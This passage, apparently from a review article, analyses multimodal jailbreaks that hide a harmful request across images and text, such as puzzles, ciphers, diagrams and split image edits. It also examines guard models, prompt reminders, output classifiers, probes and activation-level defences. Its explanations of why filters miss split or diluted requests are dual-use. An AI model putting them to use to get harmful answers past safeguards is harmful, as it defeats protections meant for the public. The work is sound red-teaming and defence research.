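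The smaller sample can't explain this. In the original test, VisCRA failed against Qwen2.5-VL on only 152 of the 750 requests. Even if all 152 had ended up in the sample of 249, the other 97 would have succeeded, giving an ASR of 39%.

The two teams may have tested different versions of the models under the same names. Sima and colleagues used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues don't give a version. Qwen2.5-VL comes in sizes from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and neither team appears to say which it tested. The success rate of the original HADES attack on Qwen2.5-VL also fell by two-thirds, so a poor reimplementation of VisCRA can't fully explain the difference. The two teams also used different judges.

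### The judge and the threshold

Sima and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model that labels each answer safe or unsafe. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rate each answer from 0 to 5 and counted ratings of 3 or more as successes. An answer that gives vague help might therefore count as a successful attack in one study and a failed one in the other.

Liu and colleagues also report average ratings, so we can calculate the most that a lower threshold could have raised the ASR in the rerun. With VisCRA, Qwen2.5-VL's answers averaged 0.43. The 10.04% that counted as successes each scored at least 3, so they contributed at least 0.30 to that average, and the other answers contributed at most 0.13. This means at most 13% of the answers scored 1 or 2, so even a threshold of 1 would have given an ASR of at most 23%. For GPT-4o, whose answers averaged 1.34, the same calculation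 gives an ASR of at most 65%.

A more lenient judge could therefore explain the gap on GPT-4o. It could explain the gap on Qwen2.5-VL only if Llama Guard labelled as unsafe a great many answers that GPT-5-nano rated 0, the score for a complete refusal. A different model size or setting seems a more likely explanation for the Qwen2.5-VL gap.

Liu and colleagues also had four judges score the same attacks. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent on GPT-5-Chat, apparently for MM-SafetyBench requests.

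| Attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking as judge | Qwen3 as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | GPT-5-nano as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 10.12 | 10.12 | 10.12 | 11.82 |
| VisCRA | 10.12 | 6.65 | 8.93 | 20.14 |
| HIMRD | 20.24 | 17.26 | 18.45 | 26.40 |
| MIDAS | 80.36 | 77.98 | 82.14 | 81.54 |

MIDAS ranks first with every judge, and its score hardly changes. VisCRA's score is three times as high with the most lenient judge as with the strictest. VisCRA scores higher than FigStep when GPT-5-nano is the judge, the same with Gemini and lower with the other two, although Liu and colleagues write that the ranking of the attacks stays strictly consistent. Changing the judge can erase or reverse a small difference between attacks but leave a large one in place.

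Success thresholds are hard to compare across papers because the scales differ. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rates answers from 1 to 5 and counts a 4 as success, while Liu and colleagues count a 3. The higher threshold is not necessarily stricter, because a 3 means partial or high-level information on the *MMJailBench* scale but complete and detailed help on Liu and colleagues' scale.

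Azulay and colleagues took a majority vote of three judges and chose the less harmful verdict when there was no majority. All three judges agreed on 3,351 of 3,975 responses (84.3%). Only 24 of the 624 disagreements were between refusal and compliance. The most common disagreement, with 221 cases, was between misunderstanding and compliance.

Full compliance is hard to judge for a reconstruction jailbreak, because the model may misread part of the request. Suppose a coded question asks how to descale a blue kettle, and the model misreads the colour and gives excellent instructions for a black one. One judge may call this a misunderstanding, while another may count it as full compliance because the instructions work equally well on a blue kettle. 332 of the disagreements were about whether an answer fully complied, which is about 8% of the responses. Differences of a few percentage points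 between attacks may result from how the judges settled such cases.

Some judges also graded their own answers. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both judges and test subjects for Azulay and colleagues, though the other two judges could outvote either of them. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the only judge for their main results, and GPT-5 had the lowest ASR of the 16 models they tested. They report that its ratings agreed with those of human experts at 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement, but they don't break this down by model. Luo and colleagues also used GPT-5 as the judge when they recorded a 95% success rate for StructBreak on GPT-5, so it can rate attacks on itself as successful.

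### The number of attempts

With the visual cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5, Azulay and colleagues report an ASR of 15.1% for one attempt and 40.9% for the best of five. If every request had the same chance p of succeeding each time, and the attempts were independent, the best-of-k rate would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, a 15.1% success rate per attempt would give a 55.9% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The actual figure is lower, probably because some requests succeed repeatedly while others almost never do. A single-attempt score therefore can't be reliably converted into a best-of-five score, and comparing two attacks requires results for the same number of attempts.

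Extra attempts can change which attack looks stronger. On Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing a word in a picture succeeded 3.6% of the time after one attempt, compared with 6.1% for the text version. After five attempts, the picture version was ahead, at 12.9% compared with 8.1%. FigStep's success rate on Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 10.1% with more attempts. The cipher has an advantage here because each attempt uses a new encoding instead of repeating the same one.

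The single-attempt rate estimates what share of an attacker's messages will succeed, while the best-of-k rate estimates how often an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts. MIDAS's scores come from one attempt and StructBreak's from up to three, so comparing them directly would favour StructBreak.

### The choice of requests

The choice of test requests can affect the success rate as much as the choice of attack. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, HIMRD succeeded on 40.20% of HADES requests, 38.30% of MM-SafetyBench requests and 2.00% of AdvBench requests (one of 50). VisCRA succeeded on 12.05% of HADES requests and 35.92% of MM-SafetyBench requests. HIMRD's success rate was therefore more than three times VisCRA's on HADES but about the same on MM-SafetyBench.

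Some of these collections are small. For an attack success rate (ASR) near 50%, the margin of error from chance alone is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 requests, and about 6 with 249.

Studies also define harm differently. In MM-SafetyBench, a missing disclaimer can make an answer unsafe, and medical, legal and financial advice was among the easiest content to obtain. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer gives actionable harmful help, and unlicensed medical and legal advice had the lowest ASR of their 18 subcategories, at 26.69%. The two studies also use different requests, but counting missing disclaimers as unsafe would raise the ASR for this kind of advice.

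The way a benchmark's makers select tasks can also favour the attacker. To build MIR-SafetyBench, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each harmful question as a multi-image task, which they then tested on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A classifier from HarmBench decided whether the answer was harmful. If it wasn't, or if the task failed other checks such as keeping its text neutral, the language model revised the task and they tested it again, for up to five rounds. The benchmark therefore measures how well tasks that worked on one model transfer to others, not how often a typical harmful request succeeds when someone spreads it over several images.

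The classifier used to select the tasks also scored all 19 models. If it tends to mistake a certain kind of harmless answer for a harmful one, tasks that draw such answers are more likely to be selected, and the same mistake then counts as a success in the final test. Scoring with a different classifier would have reduced this problem.

Selection might also raise the scores of models that resemble Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the results don't clearly show this. The 32B version of Qwen2.5-VL had the highest ASR among the open chat models, at 85.61%, but the 3B version had the lowest among the chat models built for several images, at 74.22%. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, from another developer, had the highest score of all, at 87.63%. Repeating the selection with a different test model would show how much the choice of test model affects the scores.

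### Answers that miss the request

The ordinary attack success rate (ASR) counts both misunderstandings and refusals as failed attacks. Wang and colleagues also report a conditional ASR, which excludes misunderstandings from the total and so roughly estimates how often a model complies once it has recovered the request.

In their own test, the two measures barely differed. When the instruction appeared as text in an image, models misunderstood 4.14% of the inputs, and excluding those inputs raised the ASR from 40.59% to 42.34%. Reconstruction jailbreaks can produce far more misunderstandings. Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood more than a third of the visual ciphers it was given, so the choice of measure affects its score much more. Neither Sima and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues grade misunderstandings separately, so nobody can calculate a conditional ASR from their published scores.

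### Changing one factor at a time

Most attacks change the wording, the picture and the place of the instruction at once. Wang and colleagues built MMJailBench (August 2026) to separate these effects. They combined each of 272 harmful intents with six framings, such as a story or an academic analysis, and five kinds of relevant image, and presented the instruction either as typed text or as text in an image. They gave all 16,320 resulting inputs (272 × 6 × 5 × 2) to each of the 16 models.

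The table shows the average ASR for six of the models, and then the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest ASR when each factor varies.

| Model | Average ASR (%) | Intent | Framing | Image content | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 78.38 | 73.3 | 62.6 | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.48 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 40.64 | 61.7 | 35.3 | 4.6 | 50.5 |
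| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.50 | 76.7 | 59.7 | 7.8 | 34.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.96 | 55.0 | 32.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.17 | 13.3 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that framing is the dominant source of variation. Framing had a wider gap than image content on all 16 models and than the carrier on 15, but intent had a wider gap than framing on 14. These gaps are also a poor way to rank the factors, because the distance between two extremes tends to grow with the number of options, and there are 272 intents but only two carriers. Estimating the share of variance each factor explains would be fairer.

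Framing greatly affects how often a model complies. InternVL3-8B complied with 88.42% of requests framed as stories and 0.07% of those that gave it a system role. Reconstruction jailbreaks usually include their own framing, so differences in their success rates may partly reflect how persuasive their text is.

Relevant images raised the attack success rate by 8 to 13 points compared with no image, while blank images, noise and nature photographs raised it by about 2 points or less. Wang and colleagues single out images of authorization documents, which had the largest effect. However, this comparison appears to cover only four models, all of which happen to be more vulnerable to authorization documents than to images of danger. Across all 16 models, documents had a higher success rate than danger images on nine and a lower one on seven, and the averages differ by only about 1.4 points. The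 evidence that relevant images weaken refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence that official-looking ones are especially effective.

Putting the instruction in an image lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 50.70% to 40.59%, and misunderstandings explain less than 2 percentage points of that drop. Pictures of text are evidently not a more effective way to deliver a harmful request in general, although some models are very sensitive to the change.

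GPT-5's average success rate of about 2% also doesn't show how many intents succeeded in at least one version. Each intent appears in 60 versions, so the gap of 13.3 percentage points between the most and least successful intents equals eight versions. If the least successful intent never worked, the most successful one worked eight times. GPT-5 had about 346 successes in total, so at least 44 of the 272 intents (16%) must have worked at least once. An attacker who tried every version of an intent would therefore succeed with a much larger share of intents than 2%.

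None of MMJailBench's conditions splits or encodes the request, so its scores provide little information about reconstruction jailbreaks. But the same design would work well for studying these jailbreaks. Researchers could keep the requests, framing, judge and number of attempts fixed, and change only how the request is hidden.

### Whether a harmful answer would help anyone

A judge rules an answer harmful if it decides that the answer fulfils a forbidden request. The answer could still be incorrect or easy to find elsewhere.

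Azulay and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.2 decoded a request for tools that collect email addresses from websites. The model listed ordinary, freely available web-scraping software that a beginner's programming course might also recommend. All three judges still ruled this full compliance, which was correct by their criteria because the answer was clear, useful and on task. The visual cipher had only 13 successes on GPT-5.2, so a few answers like this would make up much of its score.

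Liu and colleagues' rating scale is meant to measure practical danger. Its top score is for an answer that would let a child with no criminal knowledge carry out the request. But the judge can only estimate this from the text, so confident but wrong instructions could earn a high rating. The scale also gives higher scores to answers with many schemes and named examples, so an attack that draws out long answers may score higher even if those answers are no more useful. The policy that the judge applies is broad enough to prohibit tailored legal, medical and financial advice.

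An attack success rate (ASR) is better evidence that a model failed to refuse than that it gave someone a new ability to cause harm. Measuring that ability would require specialists to check whether the instructions work, or a trial comparing people who had the model's answers with people who had only a search engine.

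## Defences that check the request before the model answers

A developer can screen requests with a guard model before they reach a vision-language model, or instruct that model to check each request itself. In a reconstruction jailbreak, the input may appear harmless, so either check has to find the harmful request that the vision-language model will later reconstruct.

### Guards that judge each part alone

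Some guard models process only text. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) defines a multimodal guard as one that takes a picture and a text prompt together and returns one verdict. Llama Guard 3 Vision works this way and also outputs the category of harm when it rejects an input.

A text guard has little evidence of harm when the harmful words are all in pictures. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify MIDAS inputs, whose text has blanks in place of the harmful words, and report that it consistently labelled them safe. But the instructions they gave it, modelled on Llama Guard's, cover only text. The test therefore shows that the text of a MIDAS attack looks harmless, as intended. It does not show that a guard checking the text and the puzzles together would miss the attack.

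Screening the pictures separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose again that a rule forbids discussing blue kettles, and consider four messages that each pair a question about a kettle or a teapot with a picture of a blue or red square that shows the object's colour. Only the kettle question with the blue square breaks the rule. To allow the other three, a filter that judges each part alone must pass both the kettle question and the blue square, so it also passes the forbidden message. Better training can't fix this, because neither part is harmful on its own.

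A guard that reads both parts can avoid this, but only if it works out what they mean together. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video with sound, found that existing guards often miss the overall risk of a complete input. Two of them, Qwen3-Omni and GR-Omni, caught a smaller share of harmful requests when the intent was obscured than when it was direct.

### Diluting a harmful request

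A guard can also miss an openly stated harmful request if it judges a message by its overall content. Tian and Tandon (2026) calculate in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* how much harmless material an attacker would need to exploit this. Their attacker leaves the harmful task whole, adds harmless tasks such as translating a sentence, and uses a language model to combine them into one message.

They start with a collection of n tasks. Each task has a probability ε that a judge would call it harmful. The average over the whole collection is the prior, the probability of harmful intent before anyone sees the message:

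ρ = (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ) / n

The tasks in one message form a bundle. If the bundle contains k tasks, the probability of harmful intent after seeing it, called the posterior, is the average over those tasks alone:

r = (sum of ε over the tasks in the bundle) / k

The attacker hides the intent perfectly when r = ρ, a condition Tian and Tandon call prior–posterior matching. Seeing the bundle then does not change the estimated probability of harmful intent, even though the bundle contains the harmful task.

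The main result is that the attacker's difficulty depends on how strict the concealment must be. Deciding whether a bundle below a given size can match the prior exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But this hardness gives defenders little protection, because a practical filter would probably accept any bundle whose posterior is below some threshold, and the smallest such bundle is easy to find. The attacker adds the most innocuous tasks first and stops as soon as the average is low enough.

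The blue-kettle numbers fit this account if the forbidden question stays whole. The collection is the 10,000 messages, with a probability of 1 for the five that break the rule and 0 for the rest, so the prior is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. A bundle of k tasks, of which only one is forbidden, has a posterior of 1/k. Perfect hiding requires the posterior to equal the prior, which takes 2,000 tasks in total. If a filter accepts anything up to 25%, adding three harmless tasks to the forbidden question is enough.

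The formula doesn't work if the attacker splits the question. 1% of the messages that mention "kettle" break the rule, as do 0.5% of those that mention "blue". The formula would average these to 0.75%, but a message that combines the two is certain to break the rule. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the formula can't represent harm that comes only from a combination. A filter that averaged the parts would pass the split question even if the attacker added nothing to dilute it.

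The averaging follows from Tian and Tandon's assumptions that every task in the collection is equally likely to be the one the attacker wants, and that this remains true of the tasks in the bundle. A guard that scored a message by its most harmful task would give the diluted question a score of 100%, however many tasks surrounded it.

The experiments don't show which kind of filter real guards resemble. Tian and Tandon scored the individual tasks with Llama Guard 3, but they sent every combined message to the tested models unfiltered and measured how often the models failed to refuse. Qwen3-4B, a text model, complied with 3% of 100 harmful requests when each was sent alone. When the researchers also tried each request in 20 messages that each included one harmless task, the model complied at least once for 86% of the requests.

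This comparison mixes the effect of dilution with the effect of extra attempts, because each direct request had one attempt and each diluted request had 20 more in different wordings. Testing 20 rewordings without an added task would show how much the dilution contributed. On some models, more dilution also made the answers less useful to the attacker. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully an answer carried out the request, Mistral-7B averaged 0.233 for direct requests but only 0.061 when five other tasks accompanied them.

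### Reminders and checklists

The simplest defence adds a safety instruction to the prompt and leaves the judgement to the model. Liu and colleagues tested three such instructions against MIDAS and VisCRA. The first is a general reminder, placed before the user's request, to evaluate sources and avoid misinformation, conspiracy theories and illegal activities. The second adds another reminder after the request. The third is a checklist that requires the model to state whether the "reconstructed intent" involves harm, crime or self-harm, write down a decision, and continue only if it has decided that answering is safe.

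The table gives the ASR in per cent. The undefended scores match those for the small MM-SafetyBench subset.

| Attack and model | No defence | Reminder before | Reminders before and after | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisCRA, GPT-5-Chat | 20.24 | 3.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MIDAS, GPT-5-Chat | 81.54 | 39.88 | 22.02 | 35.71 |
| VisCRA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.92 | 11.90 | 10.12 | 5.36 |
| MIDAS, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.17 | 75.00 | 66.67 | 67.26 |

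On GPT-5-Chat, the instructions stopped at least four-fifths of the VisCRA attacks that had worked, and between half and three-quarters of the MIDAS ones. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they stopped at least two-thirds of the successful VisCRA attacks but only 19% to 28% of the MIDAS ones. How well a short instruction works therefore depends on both the jailbreak and the model.

Surprisingly, the checklist did no better against MIDAS than the paired reminders. Of the three defences, only the checklist directs the model to the recovered request, so it should have had a clear advantage if models comply mainly because they never re-examine what they have decoded. It beat the single reminder by about 4 points on GPT-5-Chat and 8 on Gemini. But it only matched the paired reminders on Gemini, and it did worse than them by about 14 points on GPT-5-Chat, a gap that is probably too large to be due to chance.

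The checklist's format may explain this, because its questions come before everything else in the response and no step has the model write out the recovered request. Unless the model has already solved the puzzles in hidden reasoning, it may answer "no" to each question before it has decoded the request. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest that a model often commits to the puzzle before a reminder can take effect. A fairer test would have the model decode the request, write it out and then go through the checklist.

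The role and pressure in MIDAS's text also compete directly with a safety instruction. Testing the defences against MIDAS without the role and pressure would show how much of the attack's resistance comes from the puzzles.

### Stating the intent first

Luo and colleagues tested an instruction that requires the model, before answering, to look at the image, briefly summarise its core intent and judge whether following that intent would be unsafe. The model may help only if the request is clearly safe, and must refuse if it is unsure.

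The team tested this intent-first prompt against StructBreak diagrams of 20 requests. The average ASR over six models fell from about 92% to 77%. It fell by 25 points on GPT-4o and GPT-5, 20 on Claude Sonnet 4 and 10 on GPT-5-mini. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell by only 5 points, from 20 successful requests to 19. StructBreak allows up to three attempts per diagram, so the model has to catch the request every time. A single-attempt test would probably make the defence look better.

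Luo and colleagues explain the weak result with their overload theory, in which the diagram takes up attention that the model needs to follow the safety instruction. But a model could follow the instruction faithfully and still fail, because StructBreak places each request in a respectable setting before turning it into a diagram. The model might accurately summarise the image as posing a question for an academic conference, and would then judge the request safe based on that setting.

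The summaries could show which explanation is right. If they state the harmful request plainly and the model still answers, it has recognised the request but not refused it. If they repeat the respectable setting, the model needs an instruction to look past it and consider what the answer would enable someone to do.

### Reconstructing the request for a separate check

A developer can also have one model write out the complete request and another classify it. The classifier then receives an ordinary sentence instead of a puzzle, and it doesn't need to see any role-play instructions or pressure from the attacker's text.

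In the most detailed test of this idea, *When the Editing Intent Is Split*, Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 766 image-editing requests that divide a harmful edit between words and symbols. Suppose a rule forbids pictures of people holding kettles. The user uploads a photograph of a woman holding a book and writes only "the book in the woman's hands". A second picture shows a symbol for replacement and a kettle. Each of the three inputs is harmless alone, but together they amount to a request to replace the book with a kettle, which the rule forbids.

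Commercial models often carried out such edits. GPT Image 2, from OpenAI, returned a valid and clearly harmful picture for 62.14% of the requests.

Ye and colleagues tested two guards that use the same text classifier, Qwen3Guard-4B. The text guard extracts any written words from the pictures and adds them to the user's text. The multimodal guard uses a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, to describe the complete edit in words. The researchers also tested two self-checks, which need no extra model. In one, adapted from Hou and colleagues (2026), the editing system infers the user's intention and judges whether it is safe. In the other, the system first writes out what the user wants to edit, what action to take and what the result should be.

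To show how much the symbols matter, the table compares these requests with versions of the same edits that put the whole instruction in the picture as a visual prompt, often in readable words. It gives the percentage of harmful requests that each defence rejected.

| Defence | Whole instruction in the picture | Instruction split between text and symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Text guard | 78.2 | 4.1 |
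| Multimodal guard | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Earlier self-check | 76.1 | 68.4 |
| Three-part self-check | 96.0 | 93.1 |

The text guard did better than the multimodal guard when it had words to extract, but it rejected only 4.1% of requests once symbols replaced them. The multimodal guard's rejection rate fell by only 5 points, to 65.0%. Both guards use the same classifier, so the difference comes from what the classifier received. It received only fragments in the text guard and a description of the complete edit in the multimodal guard.

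The multimodal guard still missed 35% of the split requests. The guard has to recover the request, as the main model does in an attack, and the classifier then has to reject it. The results don't show which step failed. But the guard also missed 30% of requests with the whole instruction in the picture, so symbols alone can't explain its failures. The classifier may pass some harmful edits even when it receives an accurate description.

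In other settings, the guard could be limited more by its ability to recover the hidden request. If it is worse than the main model at reading a puzzle, it will pass requests that the main model then recovers and answers. A small guard that uses little compute may therefore be inadequate for a much stronger model. Here, the multimodal guard took 1.24 seconds per request on average, and the three-part self-check took 4.37 seconds.

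### How many harmless requests the check refuses

The three-part self-check rejected 93.1% of the harmful edits, but it also rejected most of the harmless ones. Ye and colleagues made 100 harmless requests in the same split format, ran them through both self-checks, and then repeated the test with less restrictive instructions.

| Self-check | Instructions | Harmful edits rejected (%) | Harmless edits rejected (%) |
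|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Original | 68.4 | 56.0 |
| Three-part | Original | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Earlier | Relaxed | 48.7 | 45.0 |
| Three-part | Relaxed | 66.8 | 40.0 |

With its original instructions, the three-part check barely distinguished harmful edits from harmless ones. Rejecting nine out of ten requests at random would have scored about the same. Much of this is because the instructions tell the system to reject any edit it can't confidently call safe, and not to assume that the user has permission. Few edits to a photograph of a person or a document could pass.

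Under the relaxed instructions, missing permission alone isn't enough reason to reject an edit. With these instructions, the three-part check rejected harmful edits 27 percentage points more often than harmless ones, by far the widest gap in the table. This gap is better evidence that reconstruction helps than the 93.1% figure, but a service that refused 40% of harmless requests would still be hard to use.

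The harmless edits were probably harder to recognise as safe than most real ones, because Ye and colleagues kept the photographs from the harmful set and changed only the requested edits. People who type an ordinary editing request might see far fewer refusals. But the result matters for people with a legitimate reason to combine pictures, symbols and text, because a defence against split requests is most likely to affect them.

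The published results for harmless edits cover only the self-checks, so we can't tell how many the multimodal guard would have refused at its 65.0%. We also can't tell how many the model would refuse with the reminders, the checklist or the intent-first prompt, since their scores come only from harmful requests. The intent-first prompt also has the model refuse when it is uncertain, much like the self-check's original instructions. Some of its 15-point improvement could therefore come from general caution, which would also make the model refuse harmless diagrams.

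Attackers can deliberately cause false refusals. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* describes attacks that alter a harmless picture too slightly for a person to notice, so that a multimodal guard flags it as unsafe. A stricter guard could make such attacks easier.

### From editing pictures to answering questions

In both split editing requests and reconstruction jailbreaks, no single part contains the harmful meaning, and this is the similarity that matters most for a guard. The text guard should therefore also fail on question answering, because extracting words can't reveal a request that the pictures convey without words.

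The multimodal guard's success may not carry over to other attacks. The three-part self-check relies on every editing request having the same short structure of a thing to change, an action and usually a result, but a question can take almost any form. A small model can also learn the conventional meanings of the editing symbols, whereas a cipher has a new key each time and MIDAS requires solving several puzzles. The edits also come without a role to play or a respectable story, so an accurate description of them includes the harm, while an accurate description of a StructBreak diagram might repeat its academic setting.

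Requests may also be harder to judge in editing than in question answering. The same change to a receipt can be a correction or a forgery, depending on facts that the pictures don't show. A request for instructions to commit a crime is usually recognisable as harmful once it is written out, so false refusals might be less common in question answering. Testing the multimodal guard on MIDAS and StructBreak, along with harmless puzzles and diagrams in the same formats, would show whether easier judgement makes up for harder reconstruction.

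## Defences that screen the answer or change the model

A guard that checks the answer doesn't have to reconstruct the request, because the model has already done so. Whether the attacker used a cipher, a patch or a diagram, a useful harmful answer normally has to state the harmful content in words. Azulay and colleagues recommend screening answers for this reason. Their attacks get past input filters but produce ordinary harmful text, which a classifier can check without knowing how the request was encoded.

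A developer can also change the model itself, either by retraining it or by adjusting its internal activity while it runs.

### Reading the answer

Azulay and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a small text classifier, on answers to their visual cipher. It flagged most of the answers that complied and rarely flagged refusals. They attribute the misses partly to the classifier's size and partly to their own judges, which may have marked some harmless answers as compliant.

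The visual cipher is an easy case for such a guard because the model writes out the decoded request before it answers. The result for refusals is also weak evidence of how the guard would affect ordinary users, who lose nothing if it blocks a refusal. To measure that effect, researchers would have to run the guard on harmless answers, such as replies to ciphers that decode to innocent questions.

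A guard that reads only the answer can't always tell whether it breaks a rule. If the rule forbids discussing blue kettles, the model can explain how to boil vinegar and water in "the kettle" without mentioning its colour, and the same words would be allowed for a red kettle. Instructions for a serious crime are usually recognisable as harmful on their own, but GPT-5.2's list of ordinary web-scraping tools might not be, though all three judges ruled it full compliance.

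A guard can avoid this problem by reading the question too. *ShieldLM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) takes a text question and its answer, labels the answer safe, unsafe or controversial, and explains why. The researchers built it on a text-only model with 14 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues compared ShieldLM with a safety reminder in the prompt. They tested against their own puzzle attack, MIDAS, and against VisCRA, which covers part of a picture. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking and the small MM-SafetyBench subset. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

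| Attack | No defence | Safety reminder | ShieldLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisCRA | 49.70 | 14.88 | 17.81 |
| MIDAS | 99.16 | 88.10 | 48.81 |

ShieldLM stopped about half of the successful MIDAS attacks, while the reminder stopped about a ninth. Against VisCRA, the two defences did about equally well. We would expect this pattern if a long puzzle weakens an instruction to the model but affects a separate classifier less.

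However, Liu and colleagues call ShieldLM an external safety filter without specifying whether it received the input, the answer or both. If it was used as originally designed, it received MIDAS's harmless-looking text together with the answer. MIDAS also discourages the model from writing out the completed request, so ShieldLM would have had to detect the harm mainly from the answer's content. If it received only the input, the result isn't evidence about screening answers.

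Liu and colleagues also don't report how many harmless answers ShieldLM blocked. Zhang and colleagues tested ShieldLM on 1,135 question-answer pairs, 550 of them safe, and it labelled 89.3% correctly. We calculate from that accuracy and their separate scores for safe and unsafe answers that it wrongly flagged about 69 safe answers, or one in eight, and missed about one in eleven unsafe ones. The questions were deliberately provocative, so ordinary conversations should produce fewer false alarms. A service would probably still need a much lower false-alarm rate before letting such a filter block answers automatically.

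### Judging the answer as the model writes it

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The original 2025 system used one classifier for the input and another that read only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past this system and what Anthropic built to replace it.

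Some of the attacks were reconstruction jailbreaks in text. In one, the attacker scattered the pieces of a question through computer code and had the model put them together. Other attacks made the model disguise its answer, for instance by referring to chemicals as food flavourings. An output classifier that has no information about what the flavourings stand for may not flag the answer.

The replacement is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the input. It checks the prompt, then checks again every few tokens as the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues expected this to help against reconstruction because the scattered pieces often become recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them. In the kettle example, the classifier might let the coded question through and then stop the answer when the words "blue kettle" appear.

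Anthropic had people try to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table compares a rebuilt version of the older design with three newer systems. The amount of computation is given relative to the older design.

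| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | User traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Internal probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older design, but this comparison alone is weak evidence of an improvement. It had two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. We would expect about four at the older design's rate, and chance could easily explain the difference. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. That is better evidence, although the protected models differed and Anthropic changed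 the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

In their main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system, which refused 0.05% of traffic, with the original 2025 system, which was reported to refuse 0.38%. But their own rebuilt version of the original design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop doesn't depend on the new architecture. The final system blocks about one query in 2,000, and some of those blocks must be correct, so its rate of false refusals is lower still.

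The original system added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the rebuilt version added about the same, the final system would add less than 1%.

### Reading the model's own activity

The final system needs so little extra computation because it reuses calculations the protected model has already made. A linear probe multiplies the model's internal activity at each token by a set of learned weights and adds the results to get a score for harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

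Reconstruction makes such a probe hard to train. Suppose two conversations begin with the same puzzle, but the model goes on to explain a permitted red kettle in one and a forbidden blue kettle in the other. The training labels apply to whole conversations, so the shared opening is labelled harmless in the first and harmful in the second. An ordinary training method would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the opening, even though nothing forbidden has appeared yet.

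Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens with higher harm scores. They first average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't set off an alarm. If z is the averaged score at a token, its share of the training signal is

weight = exp(z) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

If the score is −4 during the puzzle and 3 once the model discusses the blue kettle, a token in the discussion counts about 1,100 (e⁷) times as much as one in the puzzle. The probe can therefore score the puzzle as harmless and still learn to flag the discussion.

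In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, which is why combining them helped. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, so the second stage also matters for people with legitimate questions.

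The user may see part of an answer before the defence flags it. In the test on recorded attacks, the researchers counted a flag at any point in the answer as a successful defence, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate.

The main text of the paper describes text attacks and reports no separate test of requests hidden in images. An exchange classifier that couldn't process the images would have to rely on the answer and any accompanying text. The probe may have an advantage, because images and text both affect the internal activity it reads. But a probe trained on text conversations may respond weakly when the harmful meaning comes from an image, just as Qwen3-VL-32B's refusal signal was weaker for harmful images than for harmful text. The system also covers only questions about weapons of mass destruction, while many requests in HarmBench and HADES concern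 fraud, hacking or self-harm.

### Removing the picture's push towards compliance

A developer can try to make the model refuse instead of blocking its answer. Wei and colleagues built a defence called JRS-Rem, which needs no retraining. It is based on their finding that the model's internal activity differs along a "jailbreak direction" between prompts it refuses and prompts it answers.

They estimate this direction at every layer from 50 answered and 50 refused harmful prompts, and scale it to a length of 1. When a user sends a picture and text, the defence measures what the picture changed, and how much of that change lies along the jailbreak direction d:

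Δh = h(picture and text) − h(text alone)

s = Δh · d

If s is more than 0.2 of the length of Δh, the defence subtracts that part just before the model writes its first token:

corrected h = h − s × d

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, and the jailbreak direction ran along the first. The text alone gives (1, 2), and adding the picture gives (4, 6), a change of (3, 4). The defence subtracts the 3, which lies along the jailbreak direction, and leaves (1, 6). The picture's effect on the second number, which might represent the kettle's colour, remains.

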